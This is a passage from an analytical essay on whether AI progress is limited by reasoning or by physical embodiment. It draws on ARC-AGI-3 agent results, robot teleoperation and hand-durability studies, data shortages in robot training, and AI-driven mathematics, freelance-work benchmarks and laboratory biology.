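Part of the gap between the two columns comes from wasted reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the software also dropped the earliest moves, and an agent that forgets what it observed has to repeat actions to learn it again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model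 wrote only a sixth as much.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the effect of thinking time more directly, because ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, its score rose from 17.5 percent on low effort to 62.7 percent on the highest, although it scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning at all, which is hard to explain. In the adapted set-up, it scored 96.7 percent with no reasoning and 98.6 percent on the highest setting. Longer thinking seems to have compensated for poor memory and to have helped little once the memory was good. However, scores in the adapted set-up had almost no room to improve.

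The highest effort setting also cost the least in both set-ups. In the standard one, the whole test cost $26,098 on the highest setting and $38,166 on the low setting. A likely reason is that the model has to read another grid for every move, so thinking that prevents useless moves can lower the total cost.

In the adapted set-up and on the highest setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models tend either to miss the rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra's run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester received about $13 per game plus a bonus for finishing. Paying that much to halve the number of actions would make sense if each action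 were a laboratory test, but not if it were a mouse click.

### Writing the rules down as a program

Agents can also replace actions with calculation outside the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to search for a plan. The agent can try moves in the program without acting in the game, so it needs real moves only to test its guesses and carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99 percent on the public games this way, with no change to the models. This score slightly overstates the method's performance because if the first model scored below 80 on a game, a second model played it and the researchers kept the better score, without counting moves from the discarded attempt.

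Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a much smaller model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agents tested guesses with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. They scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner scored 72.56 percent.

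Researchers disagree about which part of reasoning these games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success depends on perceiving the grid rather than on planning. The foundation's paper takes the opposite view. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 percent with software that gave it a strategy, so it must have been able to read the grid. On another game it scored zero with or without the software, and perception may have been the obstacle. Either way, better use of the same observations reduced the number of actions, as the reasoning claim predicts. ARC Prize adds that its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

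### Robots that think before they move

Anthropic's tests showed that language models answer far too slowly to control a robot's legs directly. But robots can still use extra computation when they have time to wait.

Embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a robot's controller write out reasoning before each movement, such as the next subtask and where the relevant objects are. It raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, by 28 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks without any new robot data, but the robot has to wait for the text. In 2025, William Chen and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from *learning* to produce the reasoning. Their faster versions ran about three times as fast as standard embodied chain-of-thought and still did better than controllers that had never learned to reason. Reasoning during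 training can therefore replace some of the reasoning a robot would otherwise do while acting.

Another approach, RoboMonkey (Kwok et al., 2025), samples a few movements from an existing controller, creates variations on them, and has a second model choose the best. This raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks but only 9 on familiar ones, probably because a controller's first choice is more often right in situations it has practised. Generating more movements kept reducing the error of the best one, but by less and less.

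Planning with a world model takes longer still. V-JEPA 2 compares hundreds of possible movements by predicting the result of each, which took about 16 seconds per movement on Meta's robot arms. The same procedure with a world model that generates video took about four minutes and did worse at picking things up and putting them down. Either delay is tolerable when objects stay still, but not when they change while the robot plans, as food does on a hot stove.

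The tasks differ too much to say in general how much thinking it takes to replace an action, but in several of them the first extra thought or action helped much more than later ones. The two-armed robot in the table is the simulated one from *JustRUA*.

| Task | Effect of more thinking | Effect of more acting | Where each stopped helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, Gemma 3 12B | Reasoning before each action: 14.8 to 23.8% | Checking finished work: 23.8 to about 28% | Thinking at about 26%; acting after too many checks |
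| Software faults, o1 | Low to high effort: 21.0 to 29.1% | Best of three attempts: 21.0 to 30.3% | Neither limit reached, but the third attempt added half as much as the second |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | Low to highest effort: 17.5 to 62.7% | Not varied; unnecessary actions lower the score | Thinking still helped at the highest setting |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, adapted set-up | None to highest effort: 96.7 to 98.6% | Not varied; unnecessary actions lower the score | Thinking added almost nothing, with scores near the maximum |
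| Two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra | Low to medium effort: 33.3 to 38.0 points | Stopping to look again: 34.7 to 38.0 points | Thinking at medium effort; limit for acting not tested |
| Robot arms, RoboMonkey | Choosing among sampled movements: 25 points on unfamiliar tasks, 9 on familiar ones | Not varied | Each added sample helped less than the one before |

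## Whether robots are limited by their hardware or their control

Thinking longer doesn't help a robot if its hands can't do what its controller decides. The reasoning claim rests on the assumption that hands are rarely the problem with today's robots. If they are the problem, even a perfect controller wouldn't be enough without better hands.

### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation offers a way to find out, because a person takes over from the robot's software while the body stays the same.

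1. Choose a task that the robot's own software fails at or does slowly.
2. Have a practised person do the task through the robot.
3. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough for the task, so control is the limit.
4. If the person fails, the limit is either the hardware or the interface, which shows the operator what is happening and turns the operator's movements into the robot's.
5. To find out which, keep the robot and improve the interface. If the person now succeeds, the interface was the limit.

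In the kitchen example, this would put the expert's mind in charge of the beginner's hands.

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's article explains why the test matters for AI. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, so an AI that reasons better than people should be able to do the same. If it can respond quickly enough, it should be able to do at least roughly what people can do with today's robots by teleoperation.

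Robots with arms show a gap similar to the one Butter-Bench found for a robot without arms. *TEAR* (2026) reports that people teleoperating a real robot arm succeeded in every attempt to pick up and place objects, while a vision-language-action model succeeded in half. A system that switched control between the two succeeded in 90 percent of attempts with the person in control only 27 percent of the time, though it took longer. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot with a similar model and succeeded more often than either the people or the model alone. The models were therefore good at much of the movement and needed help mainly at certain moments.

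The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in simulated homes, covers many more tasks. People teleoperated a simulated two-armed robot on wheels through 100 household tasks, 200 times each, taking just under six minutes on average. The contestants' software then had to do the same tasks with the same robot in at most 1.5 times the average human time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, which completed 41.2 percent of its attempts. Results vary greatly by task. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but never managed to cook Brussels sprouts or clean a patio.

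The human demonstrations prove that the simulated robot can do all 100 tasks, so control must account for most of the failures. They are weaker evidence about real robots, because a simulated gripper never wears out and simulators reproduce friction and contact poorly. In tests on real robots, part of a human operator's advantage may also be better sensing, if the operator stands nearby and sees the scene better than the robot's cameras do. As with Butter-Bench, people's success does not show how a controller could learn to do the same.

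Teleoperation also helps explain why robots are slow. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) found that an expert operating the robot took 28 percent longer than a person working directly on a simple tabletop task, and 41 percent longer on a task that involved opening drawers and sorting things into them. Autonomous robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, so if these two tasks are representative, most of the delay comes from control.

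### When the person fails too

When a person teleoperates a robot hand, a failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the fault may lie in the control rather than the hand. *Mana* (2026) tested a robot hand on tongs, pliers, clothespins and syringes. Teleoperators succeeded only about 30 percent of the time with the tongs, because they had trouble controlling the force on such thin objects. A trained controller using the same kind of hand succeeded about 70 percent of the time across all the tools.

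Changing only the operator's interface can make a large difference to what a robot hand can do. Many interfaces copy the positions of the operator's fingers onto a robot hand that has a different shape. *TypeTele* (2025) instead gives the operator types of grip that suit the robot hand, which let the same hand use scissors and spray bottles. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes an interface that let people fit a light bulb and hammer in a nail, which they could not do reliably with any of the earlier interfaces tested. Controllers trained on 50 recorded demonstrations of each task could then do the tasks some of the time without an operator.

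Operators also lack information. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) let nine people feel some of what the robot hand touched. Their success rates rose on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points, and moving an egg was among the tasks that improved most. The interface also affects speed. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people folded a towel in 157 seconds with the best of four interfaces and in 234 seconds with a virtual-reality system.

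These results mean that a robot's hardware can usually do more than teleoperation shows, because a controller connected directly to the motors and sensors doesn't need to work through an awkward glove or headset.

### Fourteen jobs for robots

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review Epoch AI published in February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots' ability to do 14 tasks without a person in control. They used a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. For each task, they rated the robot that did it best, whatever its shape.

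| Domain and task | Rating | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry:** pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99% | Close to a person's |
| Sort packages | Validated in lab | 95% in a one-hour demonstration | About 4 times slower |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the full task | 27 seconds per plug in an easier setting |
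| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | Unknown |
| **Home:** fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at first try | Slow |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | 40% to over 4 times slower |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills water | Within 2 times |
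| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | About 10 times slower |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Fragments only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |
| **Navigation:** transport a person in a building | Pilot | Probably high | Up to about 4 km/h |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, though robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Inspect things underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | Not compared |

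Many of these figures come from companies' own demonstrations, and the reliability of the underwater vehicles is inferred from years of commercial use. The ratings are also ten months old, and robot control has improved quickly since then.

Navigation is ahead mainly because small errors matter less in it. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because companies can arrange the warehouse around the robot, which nobody can do with a home.

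The review did not apply the teleoperation test, but some of its examples point to limits in hardware or control. A cleaning robot from Loki Robotics has only one arm, so it cannot close a trash bag no matter how good its controller is. The best four-legged robots run for only two hours on a battery. But Loki's robots needed teleoperators for many unusual situations, so their hardware could do more than their software could make it do.

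Poor transfer, which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck, is mostly a problem of control, because a robot's hardware is no less capable when the robot handles an unfamiliar pan. In an extreme example from *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a controller that inserted a pipe correctly 93.3 percent of the time on one robot arm succeeded in only one of ten attempts on another arm of the same model. The two arms may have differed slightly, but a person would probably have adjusted after a few tries.

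### Hooks, hands and fingertips

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), writing that "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so people had to program every motion in advance. This is good evidence about arms but little evidence about hands, since many of those machines hold only a welding torch or a simple gripper.

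Remote manipulators are better evidence. People began using them to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. In effect, they have passed the teleoperation test for decades. But Binder accepts that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that working through the machine was slower or more expensive than working by hand.

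Binder's most interesting example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with it even though it is cruder than many robot hands, so a good mind can do a lot with a crude hand. The comparison with robots is imperfect, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and may have a natural hand on the other arm. The example also doesn't show how many jobs would be too slow or difficult with two hooks.

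Steve Newman gives more weight to the hands in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). He notes that a human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have 27 such degrees of freedom, and some fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no robot hand combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Robot hands are particularly weak. Inference Magazine reports that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can hold 4 kilograms, too little to lift a full crate however well it is controlled.

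But several of the other difficulties Newman lists concern control. A robot has to find the right object in a cluttered scene, work out how to get a screwdriver into a machine, change its plan when a bolt sticks, and know where its owner keeps the supplies. Newman also thinks controlling a hand may be as hard as building one. His list therefore supports the reasoning claim for many household jobs, but it also includes some that better reasoning alone would not make possible.

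In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that touch is the crucial missing part. He describes a video from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built, even in a laboratory.

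The video also supports a more modest conclusion, because the woman did eventually light the match. Her skill, eyesight and extra attempts made up for the loss of touch in her fingertips, though this added about 20 seconds. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which many robots cannot do. A task that allows only one attempt, such as catching a slipping glass, would not have given her time to recover.

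More recent results suggest that Brooks underestimated vision. His essay quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague who had listed the lack of touch and force sensing among the limits of current robots and proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of tasks meant to be beyond them. Holson later said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence had turned a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensors, after training on more demonstrations. Vision and practice had made up for enough of the missing touch to make the tasks possible, but the robots were still far from reliable. According to Rivière and Denain, they succeeded about 52 percent of the time across the Olympic tasks and took about five times as long as a person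 to use a key.

Legs have improved faster than hands. In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with a winning time of 21.5 seconds a year earlier. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026) reports that it then crashed into the padded barrier beyond the finish line, as did several rivals. The robot had enough power to outrun any human, but it could not stop in the space available.

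### Hands that last six weeks

The teleoperation test doesn't measure durability, since a person can pass it with a robot hand that breaks the next day. Durability is therefore a separate hardware limit, and it matters most for having large effects on the world.

Warehouse robots grasp 8,000 to 10,000 things a day. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026) quotes an engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+, who says that hands from leading makers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate, even these simpler hands with fewer joints would wear out in one to two months. Another company reported that some hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. Their maker called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles under load in tests.

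More complex hands cost more and seem to last no longer. Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a company that makes such hands, says in an interview in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026) that they cost more than 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and last a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial use. In many of them, cords pull the fingers as tendons do, and the cords fail. Zhang's company says it can replace a cord in three minutes at almost no cost, which would solve much of the problem if it works in ordinary use.

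时代财经's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) reports that one robot hand costs over $6,000 and lasts six weeks. Six weeks of round-the-clock work is about 1,000 hours, so a pair of hands would cost about $12 an hour. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. By then, however, it would need new hands. Replacing them at this rate would take 40 percent of the saving, which would make the robot less profitable but not useless.

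Robot hands are getting cheaper as Chinese suppliers compete, but *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that makers have yet to show that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. For real work, many companies instead use two-fingered grippers, which are durable but cannot pick up everything in a large warehouse, so Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise.

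### A hundred thousand years of data

A shortage of training data might explain why control is poor even where the hardware is good. In a 2025 editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data then reported contained about one year of video paired with motor commands, which many robots had collected in less than a year. At that pace, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much.

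Goldberg uses the figure to show the size of the gap, not as a forecast. It assumes that companies never collect data any faster. If they collected one year's worth in the first year and doubled the amount each year, their total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. The figure also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, although most robot controllers now start from a model that has already learned about objects from pictures and text.

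Goldberg considers two substitutes for teleoperation, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it. Goldberg therefore recommends putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and saving the data they record. Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, have collected 22 years of data in four years, but this data is much less varied than a home robot would need.

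Nikita Rudin disagrees about simulation. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (2026), he argues that teleoperators cannot feel what they touch, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to imitate this. Every new shelf or door handle also requires new demonstrations. Rudin prefers to let robots learn by trial and error in simulation, where a computer can run millions of attempts. His company, Flexion, is building a platform for this, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Robots move quickly on their legs but are clumsy with their hands, which fits Goldberg's view that simulation suits walking much better than handling objects.

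Brooks objects to the kind of data as well as the amount. Speech and image recognition could learn from recordings because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sounds and pictures for people to hear and see later. Nobody has comparable technology for recording and replaying touch. If a video leaves out how hard a finger pressed, more video may not supply that information. Holson's change of mind suggests that, for many tasks, a controller can infer enough from vision to succeed at least some of the time.

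Better ways of collecting data are also reducing the need for teleoperation. In *TouchBridge* (2026), people recorded demonstrations with a device worn on their hands, seven times as fast as they could by teleoperating a robot. Controllers trained on 60 of these demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for controllers trained on 60 teleoperated ones.

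More demonstrations help, but each one helps less than the last. *SuperSuit* (2026) trained a robot to stack crates with increasing numbers of teleoperated demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 |
| 110 | 8 |
| 210 | 12 |
| 410 | 15 |

Beyond 60 demonstrations, each rough doubling of their number added three or four successes. If that pattern continued, reaching a 75 percent success rate would take fairly few additional demonstrations, but reaching the 99 percent that a warehouse expects would take far more.

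The BEHAVIOR Challenge shows how much a better learner can get from the same data. It scores entries from 0 to 1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues won the 2025 contest with 0.260. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) reports that they later scored 0.371 on the same 50 tasks, with the same demonstrations of those tasks and less time to complete them. They had mostly worked on training the model for longer and more efficiently, though it also learned from 50 new tasks. Across all 100 tasks, their model scored 0.392, while a system built by He and colleagues scored 0.615 after training on the same demonstrations. That system started from a model that had already learned to predict video, but this may not explain the whole gap, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Larchenko and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra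 control the robot on 14 tasks. Astra scored 0.639 and their trained model scored 0.108, but they had chosen tasks on which Astra did better.

The shortage of data is therefore partly a weakness in how controllers learn. A person needs only hours of practice with a new robot because a lifetime of handling things has already taught them most of the skills involved. A controller that learned more from video, text or simulation would also need fewer hours on the robot.

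For complex hands, hardware and control are complements, because the shortage of training data is also a hardware problem. Zhang told 杨 that researchers have published about a million recordings of whole robots in action but only tens of thousands of real recordings of fine work with robot hands. The data depend on the shape of the hand, so a company has to build a hand before it can train a controller for it. If the hand breaks after a few weeks, collecting the data becomes slower and more expensive.

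### Bodies that do the controller's work

A well-designed body can also reduce how much control a robot needs. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swung forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaced the energy lost whenever a foot hit the ground. With the right leg lengths and weights, a slightly wrong step led to a better one, so the machine recovered from small stumbles without a controller. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake calls such passive walkers the most beautiful robots in motion, and singles out one that Steve Collins built with Andy Ruina at Cornell University.

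Collins, Ruina, Tedrake and Martijn Wisse later described versions of these machines with small motors that let them walk on level ground. Per unit of weight and distance, Cornell's version used less than a tenth of the energy that Honda's humanoid ASIMO was thought to need. Tedrake's version learned to walk in about 20 minutes because the mechanics of its body already produced most of the motion, which reduced the need for both control and training data.

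Hands can use the same trick. Engineers have usually tried to copy the human hand. This leads to complex structures that are hard to control, according to AZoRobotics' *Could This Simple Robot Outmaneuver a Human Hand?* (2026). Aaron Dollar and Robert Howe instead built a flexible four-fingered hand with eight joints and only one motor, which pulls on all the fingers at once. A finger that touches the object stops, while the others keep closing until they touch it too. A stiff hand with a motor in every joint would need fairly precise information about the object's shape and position to grip it the same way. The stove knob with a mechanical stop worked similarly.

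Companies can also change the objects robots handle. Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, because a suction cup can grab a soft package faster and more easily than any other gripper. A robot using a suction cup doesn't have to work out where to put fingers.

These simple designs are less flexible. A passive walker cannot stop, turn or climb stairs. A hand with one motor can pick up a screwdriver without data on its exact shape, but it cannot drive a screw. That requires controlling the angle of the tool and how hard it presses, which a single motor cannot do when it closes every finger at once.

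## What AI has achieved without a body, and where it has waited for experiments

Weak hands limit some robots, but most AI systems have no hands. If the embodiment claim is right, these systems should face limits that better reasoning cannot remove. Up to late 2026, they have done best on problems whose answers people can check without a physical test.

### Proofs, programs and old radar images

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the company's newest model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The model worked from an existing proof, but it had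 to fill in all the details that mathematicians leave out because other experts can supply them. It also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which required finding something new.

Software is similar, because a model can run a program as soon as it has written it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash in the systems of the investment firm Millennium, which the firm's engineers had failed to explain after several years. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, made seven programs used in biology run up to 2.5 times faster with identical outputs. This took days, while a team of specialists would normally need weeks.

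Tan and Jaiswal could accept all this, since they grant that machines reach human level in many intellectual skills without a body. A new map of Venus is harder to square with their view, because it concerns the physical world. Fable 5.1 trained a network on radar images that NASA's Magellan spacecraft took more than 30 years ago and on an existing detailed map of a fifth of the planet. The resulting map covers a third of Venus and shows details two to three kilometres across, compared with 10 to 20 kilometres in the previous map. Fable 5.1 got new information from old observations through better reasoning, but it could do so only because people had sent a spacecraft to make those observations.

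### Freelance work

AI developers have put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming, so success there may be weak evidence of how well AI does other work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of work, using 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, video games and data analysis. Professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed the projects. The average price was $633, and half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

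An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs a physical presence, such as local photography, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as raising a website's position in search results. They also excluded work that involves dealing with clients or a team. Nothing in the index therefore requires a body or a long wait. Yet in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six, which suggests that the lack of a body is not the main thing holding AI back.

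The agents failed mostly for ordinary reasons. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

Scores have since risen quickly. The mid-2026 figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

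| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The agents' digital channel also improved, so better reasoning does not explain the whole rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50. Even $150 is well below the average price of the human work, though not far below the median of $200.

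Giving an agent more ways to act does not help if it cannot use them. In the original tests, GPT-5 passed 1.7 percent of projects when it could only type commands and 0.8 percent when it could operate a full desktop. The difference is only two projects, but the full desktop brought no benefit. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the index more than doubled, and the score on a test with simulated robots rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent, so whatever improved was useful both with a body and without one.

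The index also shows that work people finish quickly can be hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a game that runs in real time.

A score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could replace all remote workers, because the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike most jobs (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These failures are also in digital work, so a robot body would not fix them directly. The models got better at design tasks such as designing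 a ring during 2026 without handling anything, though a defender of the embodiment claim could still argue that someone who has never handled a ring will be worse at designing one.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

In biology, even a good idea has little value until somebody tests it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate an idea without a physical experiment. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose laboratory robots carry out experiments that customers specify through software.

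Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells for each one. Scientists mix DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria, and about 20 salts, sugars and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to predict which mixture will produce the most protein for the money. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper mixture. It designed a batch of mixtures, robots made them and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

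After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the best recipe made a gram of the test protein for $422. The previous record, which Olsen and colleagues set in 2025, was $698. The whole project took six months, including two months for the last three rounds.

Chemistry accounted for little of that time. Most mixtures had to sit for 20 hours while the protein formed, so six rounds would have taken five days if all the plates in each round had sat at the same time. Most of the six months must therefore have gone on other things, such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and running hundreds of plates. Some plates spent only six hours in a different machine that shook them, while others waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

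Besides loading the robots, people wrote the software instructions for every laboratory procedure and prepared the bacterial extract. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 reported that identical mixtures were giving very different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed several of the solutions to make the robots' measurements more consistent. They also bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested, but they never tried most of the enzymes it suggested because those were not for sale. The record price comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates.

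GPT-5's knowledge replaced some experiments. Before it had seen the paper by Olsen and colleagues, it proposed several ingredients crucial to their record, including ribose and potassium phosphate. But it needed measurements to find the right amounts. In the last round, mixtures with 5 to 10 units of phosphate did well, while those with more than 25 made almost no protein. More reasoning about which experiments to run had no obvious benefit. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, but some of the designs that produced the best mixtures had high scores and others had low ones.

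It is hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper, but people also supplied better DNA and a better bacterial extract in that round. The study did not compare GPT-5 with a simpler program that chose mixtures from the same ingredients, so some of the gain may have come from running more experiments rather than from better reasoning. The project tested 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI notes that a human team might run dozens of reactions in the time an automated laboratory runs thousands.

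The new recipe is also less general than a proof. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, they detected nine, but only six of those in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

### Fewer failed designs

In a second case, better design reduced the number of tests needed. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and an early step in developing such a drug is finding a molecule that attaches firmly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 publicly available programs for designing proteins and predicting their shapes, then sent its designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 target proteins, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent.

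At the usual success rate, a laboratory has to test about seven to ten designs to find one that works, but at 50 percent it needs only two. By that measure, better design replaced 70 to 80 percent of the tests. The figure depends on whether these 12 targets were as difficult as usual. The design programs were also trained on protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so earlier laboratory work replaced some of the new work.

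Testing fewer designs mostly saves money, because a laboratory can test ten at once in about the time it takes to test two. Faster design saves time, but only in the design stage. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes the company as saying that an earlier model, Mythos 5, made parts of drug design about ten times faster. If design took 5 weeks and testing took 15, making all the design work ten times faster would shorten the total from 20 weeks to 15.5. Even instant design would leave 15 weeks of testing, and a molecule that attaches well must then go through trials in animals and people.

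### Borrowed hands

Neither model had its own laboratory equipment. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes this as the normal situation for a powerful AI. He imagines a system that has no body but can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It could control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist tells graduate students.

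The Ginkgo project used both people and robots. Giving people instructions worked well for unusual jobs, such as finding out why a solution was clogging up or buying a new ingredient, while robots were better for repetitive work. Smith and colleagues say that the main expense in an automated laboratory is chemicals and disposable equipment, not staff. So a reasoner that avoids useless experiments still saves money after robots have replaced the technicians.

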